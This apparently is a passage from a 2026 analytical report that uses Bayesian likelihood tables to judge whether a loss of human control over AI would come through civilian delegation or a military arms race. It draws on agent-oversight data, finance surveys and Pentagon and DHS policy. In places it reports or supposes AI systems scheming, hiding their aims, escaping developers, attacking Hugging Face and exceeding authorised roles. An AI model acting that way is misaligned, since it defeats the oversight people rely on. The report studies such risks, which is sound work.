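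Requiring fewer approvals does not necessarily reduce oversight. A clerk who gets 400 approval requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the agent asks only about the 20 largest or strangest claims, the clerk has 24 minutes for each and is more likely to catch a serious mistake. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests come too often or leave too little time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends matching supervision to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approvals only for agents that have proved reliable.

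A company can also lose oversight while still requiring human approval for every action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if clerks approve whatever the agent proposes, the agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, with a block that stops the planted actions before they do harm.

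Some products leave little room for approval while the agent is working. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that an event such as a new email can start six of them, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, with no human involved. Five offered a way to watch critical actions live. These figures count products, so they do not show how many companies use agents this way or for what purposes.

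### How people supervise Claude

The most detailed data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. The researchers studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where they could follow a piece of work from start to finish. They also studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from customers who build their own agents on Claude. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it all themselves.

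Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

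That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with less oversight. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions should rise when approvals stop, even if people pay less attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases people were supplying technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without stepping in.

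The most experienced users may also have trusted the product more from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, which suggests they were unusually keen on it.

People may also intervene less because the agent works better. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the model recognising its uncertainty, and a model hiding its aims would have no reason to ask.

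In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the calls were in software engineering. The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic's customers may also review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

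The study does not report how many actions were both irreversible and free of human involvement, which would be the most informative figure for the civilian pathway. If irreversible actions were as likely as any others to lack human involvement, actions with both properties would make up about 0.2% of the total, or one call in 460. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. Even a small share could matter because agents make so many calls, but an irreversible action can be as minor as sending an unwanted email, which is far less serious than losing control of an economy.

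People appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is because people can't practically approve hundreds of steps, and because experienced users, who trust the agent more, probably bring it the harder tasks.

The study covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and it overrepresents jobs with many small steps. Anthropic uses the findings to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells these agents.

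Approvals are also unusually easy to give up in software, because a programmer can run the code, test it and restore the old version if it fails. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

### Decisions that are harder to undo

British finance provides better evidence about consequential decisions. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. The results on AI agents come from the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

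| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. So programmers have given up many approvals, but banks still have people make the decisions that could cost them the most.

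The firms described their own practices, however, and a regulated firm has reason to sound careful when its regulator asks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The definition of autonomy matters even more. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. If the Alliance counted agents that act within preset rules as autonomous, that would explain much of the difference.

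The British figures also don't establish a trend. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that one in 50 AI uses in the previous survey, published in 2024, involved fully autonomous decisions. That is also 2%, but it is a share of uses, while the new figure is a share of firms. Autonomy could have grown a great deal between the two surveys even though both figures are 2%.

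Finance firms already doubt that human approval will last. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports participants saying that the rise of agents challenges the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. That could work well if firms did the monitoring, but only about half of those in the October survey reported monitoring their AI continuously. For the most important systems they bought from others, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances. Only 24% said they understood such systems in depth, and a person who does not understand a system may add little by approving its output.

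Reviewers who approve decisions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. According to 凤凰网, a Wharton study simulated AI trading programs that never communicated but could still end up manipulating prices by reacting to each other's trades. A trader who checked each order might have found nothing wrong. The civilian pathway involves the same kind of combined harm.

In civilian government, the FCA is developing an agent to supervise how about 9,000 small firms report their transactions, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The regulator's market data run to a billion rows a day, far more than its staff could read, so the agent may add oversight where there was little before. But if staff come to look only at what the agent flags, it will effectively decide which firms escape attention.

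Evidence on medicine, hiring and infrastructure is thinner. Anthropic had Claude score groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, so agents seemed to be following fairly direct instructions. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Accident reports may provide better data. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its major incident reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses.

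### Measuring how much influence people keep

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that come closer to what the civilian pathway predicts. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of GDP. Unsupervised AI spending is best understood as money that AI systems spend without a person's approval, not what companies spend on data centres. For politics, their measures include the complexity of legislation and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security agencies.

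Analysts can already measure a few of these indicators. Statistical offices publish labour's share of GDP, which should fall on the civilian pathway, though probably long after companies have handed over decisions to AI. Anyone can count the words and cross-references in a law, but laws were hard to read long before AI. Measuring AI's share of GDP would require a new category in national accounts, which would otherwise count most of an AI system's earnings as its owner's profit.

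The share of major decisions is harder to measure, but a method exists for smaller ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each by whether the person or Claude had made it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The study excluded sessions in which Claude runs without a user present, which are a substantial share of its use, so these figures probably overstate people's role.

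A company could apply the same method to acquisitions, factory closures or lending policies if it kept records of who proposed what. The words "mainly make" would be hard to apply, because a board that accepts an AI system's recommendations unchanged 98 times out of 100 may have handed over the decisions, or the recommendations may be very good. Counting how often the board changes a recommendation doesn't show which is true. The company could find out by planting a few bad recommendations, since a board that was still deciding would reject most of them.

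If banks could tell when an AI agent was paying, they could more easily count and report how much money agents moved without anyone confirming the payment. The FCA has asked firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do, and to consider whether to accept payments that the agent orders, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

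Any such measure has to exclude older automation. Long before language models, trading algorithms bought shares and warehouse software reordered stock without human approval. Counting these systems would suggest that companies gave up human review decades ago, just as counting the Phalanx gun would suggest that navies did. A useful threshold might cover only payments that are large for the company, irreversible, and chosen by an AI agent rather than triggered by a fixed rule.

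### The Pentagon's code and Homeland Security's oversight

Some changes in human review do not clearly belong to either the civilian or the military pathway. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction on software came into force at the Pentagon in September 2026. The Pentagon is a military organisation, but writing software is office work, and the code might be used in a payroll system or a missile.

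The DoW (2026) instruction requires, at a minimum, that a person review and approve AI-written changes to functions critical for security or safety. The department treats all AI-written code as "unverified input" and wants it to go through the same or similar reviews and tests as human-written code. But each part of the department designs its own review according to risk, so the extent of human review depends heavily on which functions officials call critical. The instruction also calls AI a "force multiplier" and urges wider use of it.

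An army in a desperate race might be less willing to slow its programmers down, but faulty code would hurt it in any war, so the rule is at most mild evidence for the civilian pathway. Exempting weapons software while keeping the rule for payroll would be better evidence of an arms race. The exemption would also weaken control over targeting, which would be easy to overlook because an officer might still approve every strike while using software that no person had checked.

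The Department of Homeland Security has narrowed its requirement for human oversight of AI. Its January 2025 policy required human oversight of AI that affected people's safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. MeriTalk reports that a revised version requires oversight only for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on, for example, civil rights, access to government services or critical infrastructure.

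The department has more than 50 high-impact uses, which must also meet requirements such as testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal, according to FedScoop. But officials decided that some uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not, usually because the AI only supported a decision. This distinction can be weak in practice, because software that ranks cases largely makes the decision if the officer always follows the ranking.

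The revised policy still bans staff from relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. However, the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including bans, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons, so the number and scope of waivers would be more informative than the power to grant them.

Homeland Security is a civilian department, but it has armed officers and intelligence staff, and the policy also covers national security systems. The policy's stated aims include faster decisions and less paperwork, which any large organisation might want. The change therefore makes loss of control slightly more likely, but does not indicate whether it would happen by a civilian or a military route.

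### What the civilian signals are worth

The table compares these signals on the same basis as the earlier ones. Its last two rows cover what outsiders would learn by the end of 2028.

| Signal | Likelihood if military | Likelihood if civilian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users approve code edits automatically (2026) | 0.8–0.9 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Few finance firms let agents trade or pay (2026) | 0.8–0.9 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.9–1.4 |
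| The Pentagon requires review of critical AI-written code (2026) | 0.6–0.8 | 0.7–0.85 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Homeland Security narrows mandatory oversight | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.7–1.5 |
| The Pentagon exempts weapons software from that review | 0.15–0.3 | 0.05–0.1 | 1.5–6 |
| Firms routinely let AI make consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions without review | 0.25–0.45 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–1.1 |

Automatic approval of code edits is weak evidence for a civilian route because programmers would adopt it in almost any world with good coding agents, including one where the danger came from armies. The caution of finance firms is only weak evidence against a civilian route, since that route could take many years and firms would still be cautious in its early stages.

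Even the last row has a ratio fairly close to 1. Companies in an arms race also want to save money, and many would hand important decisions to AI even if the greater danger lay elsewhere. If human review of such decisions ended, a ratio of perhaps 1.2 to 2 seems reasonable in favour of losing control over keeping it, the same as for targeting.

Tracking what happens to firms that keep human review would make that estimate more precise. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put a company at a serious disadvantage. If insurers that kept human review lost customers to automated competitors, even after those competitors had made costly and public mistakes, that would support their argument. If regulators restored review after such mistakes and the insurers stayed in business, that would support Barak's view that democracies can still respond.

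### Comparing the pace with targeting

Better AI could reduce human review in both offices and armies, so comparing the two controls for much of its effect. If armies ended human review of strikes while companies still checked their important decisions, better models would be a poor explanation, because companies have those models too. A cause specific to armed forces, such as fear of a rival, would be more likely.

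The numbers below illustrate this with the probability that, by the end of 2028, human review has been routinely removed from a major army's attacks on people, from consequential business decisions, from both or from neither. The last column uses the usual starting odds of 1:2, military to civilian.

| Where review has ended | Likelihood if military | Likelihood if civilian | Ratio | Military share |
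|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 75% |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 40% |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 28% |
| Business only | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 18% |

An analyst who looked only at targeting would add the first two rows, getting likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2, a ratio of 2.5 and a military share of 56%. That share would rise to 75% if the analyst then learned that business had kept its reviews, and fall to 40% if business had dropped them too. The end of review in business would by itself reduce the military share to 26%. If the analyst then checked targeting, the share would be 18% if review continued there and 40% if it had ended. An analyst who uses this table should not also count the separate rows for targeting and business, because they describe the same events.

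The approval of air strikes is more fairly compared with decisions about loans, medical treatment or the control of a power grid than with the approval of code edits. Comparing strikes with code edits that are approved automatically would make business look far ahead of the military in removing human review. On the fairer comparison, neither sector has clearly ended review so far. Most of the British finance firms keep people in charge of trades and payments, and American officers still approve strikes, even if they look at them only briefly.

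The result can also depend on how an analyst measures pace. Suppose the share of important decisions that nobody reviews rises from 10% to 20% in business and from 1% to 5% in military targeting. The business share has risen by more percentage points (10 versus 4), but it has only doubled, while the military share has grown fivefold. It is safer to count a difference only when both measures show the same sector moving faster.

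Military secrecy is a bigger problem, because it can make business appear to be removing human review faster than the armed forces are. Before concluding this, an analyst should ask whether anyone outside the armed forces would have heard if human review of strikes had ended. Evidence that military targeting is ahead is more trustworthy, because it emerges despite the secrecy.

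## Combining the indicators into one judgement

An analyst can combine a dozen scored indicators into a single set of odds by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The result is wrong if several indicators share a cause, or if outsiders can see business much better than they can see armies. It is safer to group the indicators by cause, write down the likelihoods before the events, and correct them for what outsiders can see before multiplying. The analyst then varies the inputs to find out which ones the answer depends on.

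Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a similar procedure that a group of CIA analysts used to track the risk of war between Israel and its neighbours from autumn 1974 to June 1976. In each round, the analysts sent in any news they thought relevant, and a coordinator merged the lists. Each analyst then estimated alone how likely each item was under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combined the estimates. Zlotnick, another CIA analyst, explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that the reason for leaving the last step to arithmetic was that some psychologists had found people judge single pieces of evidence better than they add up many.

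The group's figures correctly indicated peace before the analysts' intuition did. But because no war broke out, nobody learned whether the method would have warned of one.

### Signals with the same cause

One item in the Israeli study was a finance minister's remark that the economy was one of war and scarcity. In Schweitzer's worked example, an analyst gives this remark a likelihood of 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.8 if it is not. That ratio of about 1.2 raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%. Four independent remarks of the same strength would raise it to 21%. If four ministers were repeating the same cabinet briefing, the probability should stay near 12%.

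Many AI indicators are about this weak and have a common cause. Suppose a large rise in AI capability has a probability of 0.6 under the arms-race pathway and 0.5 under the civilian one. Suppose also that four signals appear if and only if that rise happens: more data centres, higher spending, better hacking and new government contracts. Each signal then has a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the four gives about 2.1, which would raise the military share from 33% to 51%. But the first signal is enough to establish that capability has risen, so the other three, and any further signals of this kind, add nothing. The correct combined ratio is still 1.2, which raises the share to only 38%.

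Dependence can also develop as a crisis unfolds. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. At first, "no invasion" could mean either a quiet border or heavy pressure that stops short of war. After weeks of threats and military alerts, it can plausibly mean only heavy pressure, and troop movements are almost as likely under heavy pressure as before an invasion. The troop movements then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, although they would have been strong evidence if they had come first.

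The Pentagon's recent decisions raise the same problem. Its demand to use AI models for all lawful purposes is some evidence for the arms-race pathway. Once we know about that demand, the Pentagon is also eager for AI in the most plausible civilian scenario, so a new doctrine and a command for autonomous warfare are no longer surprising there.

When items overlapped, Schweitzer's group rated only one of them. The same rule covers several reports with one source. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* and The Decoder's article on AI agents describe the same Anthropic study, so the two articles and the study count as one piece of evidence.

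Multiplying the ratios for linked events sometimes gives too small a number. In the earlier comparison of targeting and business, human review ending in targeting had a ratio of 2.5, and human review continuing in business had a ratio of 1.3. Their product is 3.25, but the ratio for both together was 6, because the combination is especially rare under the civilian pathway. An analyst should therefore score closely linked events as a pair instead of assuming that any link between them weakens the evidence.

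The starting odds can also hide double counting, so the table below leaves out America's chip export controls. Pope and Jøsang go further and recommend starting with equal probabilities for any event that can happen only once, and entering every reason for favouring one side as evidence. This makes the reasons visible, although what counts as "equal" depends on how the analyst divides up the hypotheses.

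### Fixing the likelihoods

Each likelihood written down in advance also needs a date and a definition of what would count as seeing the event. No likelihood should be zero because, as Schweitzer points out, a single zero reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero, whatever evidence arrives later.

Some events are hard to score this way because they influence the outcome as well as reflecting it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to give this warning if missiles were on their way, so a mechanical use of Bayes' rule would count it as evidence of missiles. But Kennedy meant to deter the Soviet Union, and a successful warning would have made missiles less likely. Zlotnick suggests that the analyst imagine even odds before such an event and ask what they would be afterwards. A treaty between the United States and China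 to keep people in command of weapons would need this treatment, because governments sign such treaties when they fear a race, and the treaty may then prevent one. If the analyst thinks the treaty would change even odds to 2:3, the ratio is 0.67.

People also adjust numbers to get the answer they want. Schweitzer reports that this happened occasionally while the CIA published each analyst's name beside the trend line from their estimates. It almost stopped when the group made those lines anonymous and gave the analysts a separate chart for their signed opinions.

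### What secrecy hides

Suppose the probability that an army stops reviewing targets is 0.6 under the arms-race pathway and 0.2 under the civilian one. If outsiders always found out, hearing nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the military share would fall from 33% to 20%. If they found out only 30% of the time, the probability of hearing nothing would be 0.82 under the arms-race pathway and 0.94 under the civilian one. The ratio would then be about 0.87, and the military share would fall only to 30%.

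If secrecy is equally strong under both pathways, it does not weaken the evidence from a confirmed discovery. The chances of learning about the change are 0.18 and 0.06, which still gives a ratio of 3. But a government in an arms race may hide more. If outsiders found out 20% of the time under the arms-race pathway and 50% under the civilian one, the ratio for a discovery would fall to 1.2.

The possibility of false reports also makes a discovery weaker evidence. If there is a 5% chance of a false report whenever the truth stays hidden or there is nothing to find, the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1. Analysts find it hard to estimate that chance fairly. Zlotnick notes that analysts doubted Cuban refugees who described missiles partly because they doubted that the Soviet Union would do anything so foolish.

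Secrecy can reverse which pathway an observation favours. In the earlier comparison, human review surviving in both business and targeting had a ratio of 0.8, which slightly favours the civilian pathway. But if outsiders find out only 30% of the time when an army stops human review of targeting, some of the cases that look like this are ones in which an army has secretly stopped. The ratio then becomes about 1.15, which slightly favours the arms-race pathway, because the visible survival of review in business is now stronger evidence than the lack of reports that it has ended in targeting.

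Schweitzer's group scored the absence of other observed events as a separate item. They asked "How likely is it that only these events would occur (and be seen)" under each hypothesis, where "and be seen" corrects for secrecy.

### What companies choose to publish

Civilian data have the opposite bias. A company that sells AI agents benefits when customers read that other people trust those agents, so growing delegation in business is likely to become public. Suppose the probability that delegation grows quickly is 0.8 under the civilian pathway and 0.6 under the arms-race pathway. If we could observe fast growth directly, the ratio of the arms-race probability to the civilian one would be 0.75. But a company can measure delegation in many ways and publish whichever figure is rising. If it publishes such a figure 95% of the time when growth is fast and 70% of the time when it is not, the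 ratio for the published report is only 0.94.

Even an honestly reported figure may partly measure something else. Anthropic notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting Claude Code's default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product.

Armed forces also choose what to publish. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that American commanders have repeatedly promised that people, not AI, will make the final decision on strikes. They would almost certainly say this under either pathway, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, however often they repeat it.

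### Open-source intelligence on loss of control

Independent investigators could correct some of these biases. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people outside governments and AI companies could detect a loss of control from public information. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety.

The paper describes two threats. In one, an AI agent escapes from its developer and gathers money and computing power. In the other, an institution gives an AI system legitimate access, and the system gradually goes beyond what anyone intended. These threats do not correspond to the military and civilian pathways. The paper illustrates the second with a defence ministry's logistics system that reroutes supplies on its own judgement until front-line troops run short, but the same could happen in a hospital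 or a bank. An analyst who treated every case of an authorised system exceeding its intended role as support for the civilian pathway would misclassify the defence ministry example.

Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 kinds of trace by how feasible they are to detect and how much they would reveal. Only two rate high on both: transcripts in which users report an AI system disobeying or manipulating them, and work far more thorough or sophisticated than its purpose requires. These could reveal a system that is out of control, but not whether the wider danger is civilian or military. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are more useful for that question because they name the buyer, although Bollinger and colleagues rate them only medium for how much they would reveal.

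The transcripts also come almost entirely from civilian use, because soldiers using a classified system do not post their conversations online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold.

The division of sources into open, semi-open and closed helps correct for secrecy. Budgets and code repositories are open to anyone. Network traffic to the companies that run the largest models is semi-open, and one interviewee called monitoring it the most reliable method available. System logs are closed, and an agent running entirely on its owner's hardware leaves almost nothing for outsiders to see. An analyst could assume a 90% chance of noticing a change in a published budget but only a 10–30% chance of noticing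 one recorded in military logs.

Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory because they had no confirmed case of a rogue AI to test them on. Their findings on AI behaviour rely on three experts. An engineer they interviewed said that years of attempts to detect unusual computer activity automatically had never really succeeded. They warn that AI companies are interested parties, whether they are publishing safety reports or dramatic stories of AI going rogue. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face came a few weeks after the paper and could serve as a test of the methods.

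### The full table

The table covers the signals that had appeared by early December 2026, grouped by their likely cause. Most of the likelihoods are unchanged, but the figures for China widen an earlier estimate into a range. The row on unreviewed attacks assumes a 10–20% chance that outsiders would already know of them under the arms-race pathway, and a 3–8% chance under the civilian one. The ratios use the midpoint of each range, and only the rows marked "yes" count towards the total.

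| Likely cause | Signal | If military | If civilian | Ratio | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works and sells | Computing power and AI spending grow fast | 0.75–0.85 | 0.7–0.8 | 1.07 | Yes |
| | Models do longer tasks unaided | 0.85–0.95 | 0.85–0.95 | 1 | |
| | A general model makes a large jump in hacking | 0.75–0.9 | 0.7–0.85 | 1.06 | |
| | A lab's agents seriously misbehave | 0.7–0.8 | 0.7–0.8 | 1 | |
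| | Leading labs hold defence contracts | 0.9–0.98 | 0.85–0.95 | 1.04 | |
| | Civilian agencies buy the same models | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–0.95 | 0.92 | |
| | Experienced users approve code edits automatically | 0.8–0.9 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.94 | |
| The Pentagon wants AI in combat | AI helps choose targets and people approve them | 0.85–0.95 | 0.75–0.9 | 1.09 | |
| | The Pentagon demands all lawful uses | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.50 | |
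| | It plans a command for autonomous warfare | 0.4–0.6 | 0.25–0.4 | 1.54 | |
| | Doctrine envisages AI initiating actions | 0.6–0.8 | 0.35–0.55 | 1.56 | Yes |
| The state has not taken over the labs | Private defenders get Mythos first | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.71 | Yes |
| | The government blacklists a leading lab | 0.1–0.15 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.83 | |
| Institutions' demand for human review | No army is known to attack people routinely without it | 0.8–0.9 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.90 | Yes |
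| | Few finance firms let agents trade or pay | 0.8–0.9 | 0.65–0.85 | 1.13 | |
| | The Pentagon requires review of critical AI-written code | 0.6–0.8 | 0.7–0.85 | 0.90 | |
| | Homeland Security narrows mandatory oversight | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 | 1 | |
| Rivalry with China | China plays little visible part in events | 0.4–0.6 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.63 | Yes |

The five counted rows multiply to about 0.67, which slightly favours the civilian pathway. The next table applies this figure to readers who start at 2:1 for the civilian pathway, at even odds, and at 2:1 for the arms-race pathway. The third column shows how far the answer could move if every likelihood were at the end of its range least or most favourable to the arms-race pathway. The last column shows what multiplying all 18 rows would give if they were treated as independent.

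| Military share at the start | After the five counted rows | Full range | After all 18 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 25% | 9–54% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 16–70% | 58% |
| 67% | 57% | 27–82% | 73% |

The evidence has barely narrowed the two readers' initial disagreement, and neither has a good reason to change sides. The extremes of the range are unlikely, since reaching them would require all ten likelihoods to be wrong in the same direction.

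### What the answer depends on

Double counting reverses the direction of the result. Multiplying every row makes both readers more inclined towards the arms-race pathway, mainly because three decisions by the same department multiply to 3.6, whereas counting one row per group makes them less inclined. The right weighting may be somewhere in between, since a contract demand and a new command do not simply repeat a doctrine. If each of those two gets half weight, by taking the square root of its ratio, the total is almost exactly 1 and both readers' views stay essentially the same.

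Removing one counted row at a time shows how much each one matters. Without the row on computing power, the first reader's military share goes from 25% to 24%. Without the row on doctrine it is 18%, and without the row on China it is 35%, slightly above the reader's starting share. The small tilt towards the civilian pathway therefore depends largely on how little is visible in China, which secrecy can also explain. Better information about China would be far more useful than another estimate of data-centre capacity.

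Stronger evidence would bring the two readers' estimates closer together. Suppose that by the end of 2028 armies are known to have stopped reviewing strikes while businesses have kept their reviews, which has a ratio of 6. If this replaces the present row on human review and the other counted rows keep their values, the first reader's military share rises to 69% and the other's to 90%. A known government data centre among the ten largest would raise both shares further, but its ratio of about 4 should not count in full, because a hawkish government could have caused both the data centre and the end of strike reviews.

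If neither has appeared by then and business has kept its reviews, the shares are about 22% and 53%, assuming outsiders would learn of a change in targeting only 30% of the time. After two more uneventful years, the readers would still disagree nearly as much as they do now.

### Signs that the judgement is going wrong

Likelihoods that change after the event are the clearest warning. Suppose an analyst gives a rise in the defence share of AI spending a likelihood of 0.6 under the arms-race pathway and 0.2 under the civilian one. After the share rises, the analyst decides that the rise was always fairly likely under the civilian pathway and changes 0.2 to 0.5. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, which removes most of the evidence for the arms-race pathway. If there is a good reason for the change, such as a war that made every government rearm, the analyst should keep both figures, date the second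 and give the result for each. The entries above for 2026 lack this protection.

Another test doesn't require dated records. An indicator's likelihood ratios must average 1 when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability under the civilian pathway. Suppose an indicator has a 0.6 probability of appearing under the arms-race pathway and 0.2 under the civilian one. Its ratio is 3 if it appears and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it passes, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. An analyst fails the test by treating an admission that human review has ended, a denial and silence all as raising the probability of the arms-race pathway, because no consistent set of likelihoods allows that.

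Disagreement about whether an event has happened suggests that the indicator is vague. Several of the signals above could cause such disagreement because "seriously misbehave" and "routinely" have no agreed threshold. A usable version would be something like "at least a quarter of the banks in the Bank of England's survey let AI agents approve loans without human involvement".

A signal can also stop distinguishing between the pathways while analysts go on counting it. Defence contracts for AI labs might once have suggested an arms race, but after four leading labs had them, a fifth would be expected under either pathway. Zlotnick makes a similar point about statements of policy. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. That assurance became weaker evidence each month, because governments change their minds.

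Schweitzer's group dealt with this by discarding evidence older than a fixed period and recalculating from the starting probabilities, which it also updated at intervals. That suited a question about war within the next 30 days. A loss of control may take decades to develop, so discarding everything from 2026 would lose facts that still matter, such as who owns the data centres. Promises, plans and draft doctrines go out of date much sooner, and an analyst should score them again whenever the government changes or an army acts contrary to them.
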